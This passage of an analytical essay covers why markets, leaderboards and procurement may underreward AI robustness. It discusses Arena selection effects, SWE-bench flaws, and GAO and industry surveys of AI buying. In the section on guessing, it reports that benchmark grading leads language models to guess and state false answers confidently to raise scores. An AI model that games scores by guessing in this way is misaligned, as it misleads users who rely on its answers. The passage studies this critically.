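Even a fully informed buyer may choose the less robust system if the harm from mistakes falls on people outside the sale. System B makes 66 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases than system A, which saves the buyer $3,300. Suppose each mistake also costs a patient or customer $200, and B's robustness costs $5,000 per 1,000 cases. B would save everyone together $16,500, far more than its robustness costs, but a buyer who counts only its own losses will still choose A because its $3,300 saving is less than the $5,000 cost.

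Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality, and the usual example is pollution. *Information Security Economics* recounts that Camp and Wolfram applied the idea to computer security in 2000 and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, modeled on carbon credits. Anderson's 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, uses an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer user might gladly pay $100 to protect a machine against attack, but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Moore gives the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that exposed the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017. Much of the damage fell on those people and on other organizations, so Equifax had too little reason to prevent it.

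The best evidence that incentives matter comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless, which eventually led to widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Moore notes that banking technology varied little between countries, which makes liability a plausible explanation. But the comparison covers only a few countries, and they may have differed in other ways.

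### Why being early can be worth more than being robust

Even a developer that would eventually profit from robustness may put it off. Anderson lists three features of information technology that favor speed:

- A product often becomes more valuable as more people use it.
- The first copy is expensive to make and later copies cost almost nothing.
- Customers who have built their work around one product find it costly to change.

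Together these tend to leave one or a few companies with most of the market, so a company gains a lot by arriving first. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. Software platforms also need other companies to write programs for them. Strict security makes that work harder, so a platform may attract more partners by leaving security out.

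Suppose a market is worth $20 million, and the first company to release a product wins 60% of it while the second wins 30%. If another six months of testing would drop a company from first to second, the delay costs it $6 million. If the testing would save only $2 million in repairs and compensation, the company earns more by releasing now. But if the first company wins 40% and the second wins 35%, the delay costs only $1 million, and the company earns more by continuing to test. Deployment pressure is therefore stronger when an early lead lasts longer.

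Microsoft put off making Windows secure. Moore writes that the system remained quite insecure until well after it dominated the market. The company then invested heavily in security for Windows Vista, which arrived late and over budget and still had significant problems. Waiting to add security had been rational, but it made the work more expensive.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A company that sends questions to a model through a standard interface can try a competitor's model fairly easily. Switching is harder for a company that has tuned its instructions, tools and tests to a particular model. Easy switching reduces the reward for being first, but it may also make leaderboard rankings matter more, because customers can move to a new model whenever it takes the top spot.

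### When competition increases safety

A recent model gives more reason for optimism. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving wrong legal advice about a cancellation. The agency is then fined or loses reputation.

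The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm may add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only itself but suits its business better. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. Each firm adds training until the combined amount reaches

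k = (β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, β measures how quickly training reduces those accidents, and λ is the price of a unit of training. A measures how much a firm's profit depends on its costs.

Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, and it ignores what the rivals lose. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, the firms' target under Tsoy's formulas is about 1.5 times the level that maximizes industry profit. This target is roughly 3% below the level that is best when consumers' gains from lower prices are also counted. With eight or more firms, it would be above that level.

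However, adding competitors does not always increase safety. With more firms, each earns less profit and so gets less return on safety training. In the same example, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's target by about a third.

The provider may invest too little in training because it bears the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and its training carries over to the firms' work with diminishing returns (a square root). If the firms still add training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't because each bargains separately. The final products are still as safe in this case, since the firms make up the difference, but each firm pays for work that the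 provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does so much training that the firms add none, its decision alone determines how safe the products are.

Tsoy also uses the model to compare several policies:

| Policy | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fines for accidents | Increases it | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Minimum safety level for firms' products | Increases it if the minimum exceeds what firms already choose | Firms may give up AI if the rule is too strict |
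| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum | Increase the total only if the minimum exceeds the firms' own target | The provider may leave the market |
| Subsidies to firms | Increase the total if firms are doing some training | Cost public money |
| Subsidies to the provider | Increase the total if firms are doing none | Cost public money |

Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change little in this model, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees. Adding liability for the provider makes safety training more valuable but also reduces the profits that justify investing in it. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety regulation can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

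These conclusions depend on assumptions that remove much of the problem. The firms know how safe the model is and how much safer more training would make it, so a market for lemons cannot develop. They pay for their accidents, and safety training never makes the product less useful. Tsoy also assumes similar firms and perfect enforcement of rules, and excludes catastrophic risks. The main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including this harm in an extension does not always justify more safety training, since safer systems are cheaper to run and firms may use them more.

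The optimistic model therefore fits a travel agency that hears complaints about bad advice every day and loses customers over it, but it fits less well where failures are rare or harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

### How far reputation can help

Even without regulation, sellers have ways to overcome buyers' doubts. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licenses. Customers can retaliate against a brand that disappoints them by no longer buying it. A chain restaurant beside a highway relies on this to reassure travelers who will never get to know the local alternatives.

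The threat works only if customers discover the truth soon enough. In the earlier example, a developer that sells a robust system for $3,000 earns $800 a year from each customer. If it secretly supplies the fragile version at the same price, it earns $2,400. Each year of undetected cheating therefore brings an extra $1,600, equal to two years of honest profit. If the customer notices after one year and leaves for good, cheating pays only if the customer would otherwise have stayed for less than two more years. If the fault stays hidden for five years, an honest developer would need more than ten further years of business to earn more than the cheater, even before discounting future income.

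Reputation should therefore work well against frequent failures and poorly against rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a buyer that handles 1,000 cases a year would see it about once a decade. Buyers could learn faster by pooling their experience, but Moore observes that companies prefer not to disclose attacks on their systems and seldom discuss what the attacks cost. A developer with many customers has more to lose from a public scandal, which may protect buyers whose records are too short to reveal a problem.

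Outside testing could show buyers how robust a system is before they buy it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that an AI agent's spending limit should depend on its worst result in three robustness audits, so that strength in one area could not make up for weakness in another. The limit would also shrink over time unless the agent passed a new audit. Developers could then earn more by improving robustness. But the audits would become the new score, and developers could put less effort into preventing failures that the audits measure badly.

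Who pays the tester also matters. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating computer security, the government tested products it intended to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller hires a commercial laboratory. Anderson argues that this encourages sellers to look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions. He writes that the Common Criteria had proved unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

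## Do leaderboards reward robust systems?

A seller that hires its own tester can look for a lenient one. Public leaderboards avoid that problem because every model takes the same tests or is rated by the same visitors. The best-known leaderboard for language models is Chatbot Arena, which began as a Berkeley project in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

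Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves for sports rankings. Each AI model i has a strength πi, and its chance of beating model j is

πi / (πi + πj)

Arena puts these strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

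A vote records which answer one visitor preferred on one occasion. It doesn't show whether the model would do as well on a second attempt, and the visitor may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently. A model can therefore rank high without being robust, even if every vote is honest.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers often finish training with several variants of a model and have to pick one. Arena lets them test unreleased variants anonymously on its visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies used this option far more than others. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it, an imperfect method. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants in one month shortly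 before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google tested ten in early 2025, and university laboratories tested none. A developer could publish the best result and keep the others private.

This inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical variants each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck typically moves the score by about that much. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer's top-scoring variant will appear about 20 points better than it is.

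| Variants tested | Average overstatement if the standard error is 10 | Average overstatement if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few extra variants. More votes also help, since quadrupling them halves the standard error.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They then submitted two variants of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

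LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper. It notes that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score exploits that noise. The intervals were roughly 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10.

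The operators had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores. A 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the noise in their own experiment. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches a standard error of 5 in the table. So luck alone probably adds 10 or 20 points, enough to change a model's rank where scores are close but not to make a weak model look excellent.

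Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random variation with the same standard deviation. The top scorer of 27 will then appear about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect a real advantage in pleasing Arena's visitors. The scores will barely reflect differences in how consistently the variants answer the same request.

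### When the ranked model is not the released one

Llama 4 also showed that a high rank may belong to a model that isn't publicly available. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change their rules.

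The rules now address part of the selection problem. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, extends a similar label to every model that visitors had rated anonymously before its release. A developer that wants a public score for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Otherwise, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

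As new votes come in, the part of a model's score that came from luck gradually shrinks. Suppose 3,000 votes from before the release overstate a model's score by 20 points. If Arena counts old and new votes together, 2,000 new votes will cut the overstatement to 12 points, and 27,000 new votes will cut it to 2.

Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score, forbidding developers to withdraw results, and limiting each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. The operators say that such testing has always been open to everyone, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Even when the same rules apply to everyone, they favor companies that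 can afford to train many variants.

### What developers can learn from the votes

A developer that runs its own model for Arena also sees every request that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and it understood the paper to claim only 8.8%. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to call open.

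Past requests are useful because visitors repeat them. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They measured how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred each copy's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the collection of exam questions.

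| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. A developer that wanted a better rank could apparently get one without making the model better at other work. But LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena, where people vote. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on the two are 98.6% correlated. That correlation comes from comparing many ordinary models, however, and might not hold for one trained on the same kind of requests. The experiment shows that this kind of specialization is easy, but it did not measure how much companies do it.

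Arena's requests also differ from those in most workplaces. It excluded requests longer than 12,000 characters, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. Russian requests rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model keeps the score it earned on the older mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others as well. They counted 205 models that had almost stopped receiving votes, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it retires.

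### Why guessing raises a score

Leaderboards with fixed questions don't depend on voters' preferences, but their grading can reward another kind of unreliability, which is guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer. If a model has any chance p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p, while admitting ignorance scores zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

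Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six right. The second model scores higher, 76% to 70%, but it also gives 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

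p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is three points (the 2025 paper misprints this as two). Answering therefore has an expected score of 0.6 points at 90% confidence and −0.6 at 60%. In the example with two models, the cautious one would still score 70, and the one that guesses would score 76 − 3 × 24, or 4.

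Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. The right penalty depends on the use, since a false answer about an elevator's capacity can do more harm than one about an acronym. If a benchmark includes the penalty in the question, developers don't have to agree on a single value, and the results can show whether a model guesses less when the penalty is higher.

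Two models from OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, differ in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But InfoQ (2025) reports that o4-mini answers 75% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 26%. GPT-5-mini declines to answer more than half of them. One reader objected that nobody would use a model that declines so often. That may be true of casual users who would rather have a guess than nothing, but a buyer who must check every answer would probably prefer GPT-5-mini.

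*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce false answers on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The method reduced both wrong and correct answers for all four models. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject it, unless mistakes also carried a large enough penalty to make it worth adopting.

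Even with better grading, models would still give some false answers. Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining produces mistakes even when the text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthday questions. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions, but only if the model can tell which ones they are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. Gemini 3.5 Flash might gain little from the option to decline, because its stated confidence barely separated its successes from its failures on GAIA.

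Training can help to some extent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports experiments in which giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The grading also treats a harmless mistake on a question the same as a dangerous one.

### When the test is faulty

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can stop distinguishing good systems. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the project's automated tests succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers checked the problems, with three reviewing each one. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the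 problems still contained errors.

The true figure was probably higher. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected working solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, close to what the leading models already scored. Any further progress might have come from guessing what a faulty test expected.

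OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. This is called contamination, and it is hard to prevent when both the problems and the human solutions are on the web. Epoch AI blocks network access during its tests and deletes the later history of each project so that a model cannot look up the solution, but neither measure helps if the model has already memorized the solution. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

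The tests also accepted poor work. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review solutions that had passed. They would have rejected about half. The study covered only three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems. Still, a buyer who took a score of 80% to mean that a model could finish four in five such jobs would have been badly misled.

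Even with perfect tests, the score would leave much out. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, note that it mostly covers simple bug fixes in familiar projects. At 80% on the 484 problems that Epoch AI uses, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly without any change to the models. The score also averages single attempts, so it doesn't measure how consistently a system solves the same problem.

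### Do stricter tests change what developers do?

Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, has tried to correct the mismatch that METR found. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether a change works, whether it breaks existing features and whether it follows the project's conventions. The agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

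Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 with larger tasks and more kinds of work, including security fixes. The human solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Some criteria are "blocking", so a solution that fails one gets zero however well it does on the rest. Good style therefore can't make up for a serious defect, as it could in a simple average. In the multitask model, blocking criteria raise the reward for whatever robustness the maintainers thought to include.

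| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Fewer than eight points separated the six models on the older version, compared with nearly 22 on the new one, where SWE-2 falls from third place to last. Cognition, which makes SWE-2, has a financial interest in the ranking, but it published a result that makes its own product look worse.

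The same pattern appears on another benchmark of programming agents. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives SWE-2 a score of 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and Fable 55.8%. Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, scores only 21.5% there, so much of the weakness was probably present before any tuning Cognition did to the older test. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the older tests would have seen two nearly equal models.

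Some evidence suggests that developers respond to such changes. OpenAI stopped reporting a benchmark on which its models scored well, and Cognition used FrontierCode 1.1 as the main evidence for SWE-2 at launch. But a developer can use a new score in an announcement without building a more robust product. GPT-5-mini is a more interesting case because it admits ignorance more often, and OpenAI released it even though this slightly lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. OpenAI evidently cared about more than leaderboard scores, though leading models still differ widely in how often they guess.

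Leaderboards have made less progress on repeated runs. τ-bench and Princeton's tracker measure whether agents succeed every time, but FrontierCode's main score is still an average over tasks. Running 500 tasks five times costs five times as much as running them once, and usually makes every model look worse. Arena has taken a small step with agents. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, its "Bash Reliability" score, revised in October 2026, tracks how often an agent's commands to a computer fail because of the agent's own mistakes.

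### Why buyers still need leaderboards

Without leaderboards, buyers would depend on tests that each developer chose. A company that wanted to compare 20 models on 1,000 of its own cases would have to run 20,000 trials and grade the results. A leaderboard does similar work once for everyone, tests each model the same way, and is free for buyers. By May 2025, Arena had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models. New requests arrive every day, so Arena's questions are harder to memorize than those on a fixed test.

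Publishing the results also lets outsiders find mistakes. Singh and colleagues relied partly on Arena's released data, and METR reviewed solutions from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified. A developer's private test would have been much harder to challenge. Singh and colleagues praise Arena for giving ordinary users a say, and want to reform it rather than close it.

Large differences in score remain useful, as the studies of image models and agents found. A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard to narrow 20 candidates down to three or four, then test those on its own cases.

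## What do buyers check before they adopt a system?

To test a few shortlisted systems on its own cases, a buyer needs expertise, time and a clear idea of what the system must do. A large organization usually buys an AI system in six steps, and evidence about robustness can be lost at each one.

| Step | How evidence on robustness can drop out |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The buyer asks for a function but sets no limit on failures |
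| Bids | Vendors choose which results to present |
| Evaluation | Nobody on the buyer's staff can judge those results |
| Pilot | Rare failures don't show up in a few hundred cases |
| Award | The contract gives the buyer no right to further tests |
| Updates | The vendor changes the model, and earlier results may no longer apply |

### How federal agencies bought 13 AI systems

Most of these gaps appear in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors examined 13 purchases by the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government. They analyzed 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed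 the officials who worked on them. The systems ranged from face matching at airports to software that detects seizures. The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common each problem is across the government.

Officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce all reported difficulties in six areas:

- finding technical experts
- securing rights to data and intellectual property
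- slow procedures and unsuitable types of contract
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing early and continuing to evaluate
- understanding prices and total costs

Maven is a military program that searches geospatial images for possible targets, which people then assess. The deployment pressure came from the buyer, the Department of Defense, which first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

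Sometimes the buyer has no requirements for the AI it gets. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warns that without contract terms for AI, they may face unexpected costs or a system that becomes less reliable over time.

VA's Automated Decision Support program uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Officials told GAO they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. A buyer in that position may have to rely on whatever results the vendors present. At the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed the purchase of a system for detecting unusual network activity.

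In its April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office encourages agencies to try out a system before they award a contract. For independent evaluations, the office tells them to use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use as closely as possible. This would prevent contamination and bring the test close to the buyer's operational profile. But someone has to assemble the data and decide what counts as a failure, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

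### What a pilot can and cannot catch

Some agencies tested systems before committing to them. Maven officials gave several vendors fairly small contracts to compare their systems first. GSA ran reliability tests on several models before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to chatbots. VA paid for a system to screen veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, but dropped it in January 2023, before it went into regular use, because officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

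These buyers did more than accept a vendor's figures, but a short pilot can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 cases and the pilot covers 500. The chance that the pilot contains no such mistake is (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. If the buyer then handles 50,000 cases a year, it can expect about 25 serious mistakes a year.

Buyers can also lose evidence they already have. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Its officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected distribution shift to cause further errors on images from regions not covered in training. They told the vendor how the model could improve but kept no record of this feedback. FEMA went on using the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO points out that staff elsewhere in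 the country might not have learned how reliable the system was. FEMA has since retired the system.

Another FEMA program shows how testing can conflict with speed. The agency wanted a language model to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials placed an order under an existing one. This limited the terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA has retired this system too. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, which is long enough for the tested model to become obsolete. GSA has since issued AI-specific rules for new contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules were due to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific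 acquisition rules*).

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. VA kept no such record for the suicide-prevention system, although it was buying several other systems for the same purpose. GAO recommended that each agency collect these lessons and share them through a common repository. All four agreed, but in July 2026 GAO still listed every recommendation as open. Until the agencies act, a weakness that one of them discovers does little to change what the next demands from the same vendor.

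### How companies handle unreliable agents

Companies can buy faster than governments. Many also build their own agents on a model rented from a developer, which makes them both buyers of the model and developers of the agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 agent developers between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in regular use or in a pilot.

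Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, about 74% had people check the agent's output, and 52% used another language model as a judge. The researchers describe human evaluation as the primary method, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% mainly shows how common human evaluation is. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 90%.

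The teams also limited how much their agents did without human intervention. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work after ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

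In the interviews, teams described other limits:

- One agent investigates faults in a running computer system and writes reports, but it cannot change anything.
- Agents that do make changes first work in an isolated copy, where automatic rules check the result.
- Some teams release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there cost less and experts are close at hand.
- Two teams have a language model rate its confidence in each answer. They send the doubtful ones to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.

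Checking a random sample of confident answers is a sensible precaution, because some models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. But it does more to estimate how many mistakes there are than to prevent them. If 100 of 10,000 confident answers are wrong and experts check a random 5% of the answers, they will find about five of the mistakes.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They compared versions on live users, collected complaints and monitored results. The other five built their own test sets. Regulated fields often have no public test data, and one team spent months collecting and labeling its own. Another team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval, and the team learns about some mistakes only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is late.

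Younger companies appear to test even less. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products, all connected to one startup accelerator, in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. Nine relied on a small set of model answers and manual inspection, and only three had structured test data with automatic scoring. In 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work.

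Sixteen of the 27 (59.3%) reported unstable or inconsistent output, the most common technical complaint. Nineteen had little or no confidence that a new model or a change to their instructions would improve their product. Pan and colleagues found a similar worry about updates, because an agent's instructions and checks can depend so closely on one model's behavior that a newer model breaks them. At least one team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. A higher benchmark score for the new model would not have shown whether that team's agent still worked.

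### Does supervision weaken the demand for robustness?

These results count against the idea that buyers trust fragile systems because of high scores. Reliability was the leading problem in both surveys, and the teams that Pan and colleagues studied accepted less capable agents in order to keep them under control. However, both surveys may overstate how careful buyers are in general. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and they studied agents that had reached actual use. Their main results would therefore leave out a company that trusted a high score, skipped the checks and abandoned the project. Most respondents were engineers, who may be more skeptical than the managers who approve a purchase.

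Supervision can also reduce what a buyer will pay for robustness. In the workplace with 20% unusual cases, system A makes 136 mistakes per 1,000 cases and system B makes 70. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs the buyer $50, a reviewer costs $1 per case and catches 90% of mistakes, and each caught mistake costs $5 to correct. The table adds a hypothetical system C that makes ten mistakes per 1,000 cases.

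| System | Mistakes per 1,000 cases | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136 | $6,800 | $2,292 |
| B | 70 | $3,500 | $1,665 |
| C | 10 | $500 | $1,095 |

Review cuts B's advantage over A from $3,300 to $627, because the reviewer catches most of A's extra mistakes. If B's robustness costs $1,000, a buyer who reviews everything will sensibly choose A. If the reviewer caught only half the mistakes, B's advantage would be $1,815.

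A much larger improvement still saves the buyer money, because C is good enough to work without a reviewer and so costs $1,165 less than a supervised B. On these figures, dropping the review saves money once a system makes fewer than about 25 mistakes per 1,000 cases. Supervision therefore gives buyers less reason to pay for moderate gains in robustness and more reason to pay for gains large enough to replace the reviewer.

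To earn that reward, a developer has to convince the buyer that review is no longer necessary. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 25 in 1,000 takes about 120 trials without a failure. But if an unnoticed mistake costs $5,000, review is worthwhile until mistakes are rarer than about one in 4,500, and showing that takes about 13,500 trials without a failure. So where mistakes are expensive, a buyer may keep its reviewers for years, even if the system is already reliable enough to work without them.

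This calculation shows what could happen, and neither survey measured what buyers would pay for a more robust system. But buyers who accept mistakes now may not do so for long, since several companies that supplied tasks for *AlphaEval* raised their standards as agents improved. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of 53 respondents would let an agent take minutes or longer to respond, so many of them would have time for it to check its work or attempt a task twice, if that made it more reliable.

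Companies' reasons for using agents are less encouraging. Among 66 respondents, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues explain that a team can measure time saved almost immediately but may need a long time to show that risk has fallen. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can therefore arise within the buyer's organization if managers judge a project by the hours it saves.

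### Do benchmark scores decide purchases?

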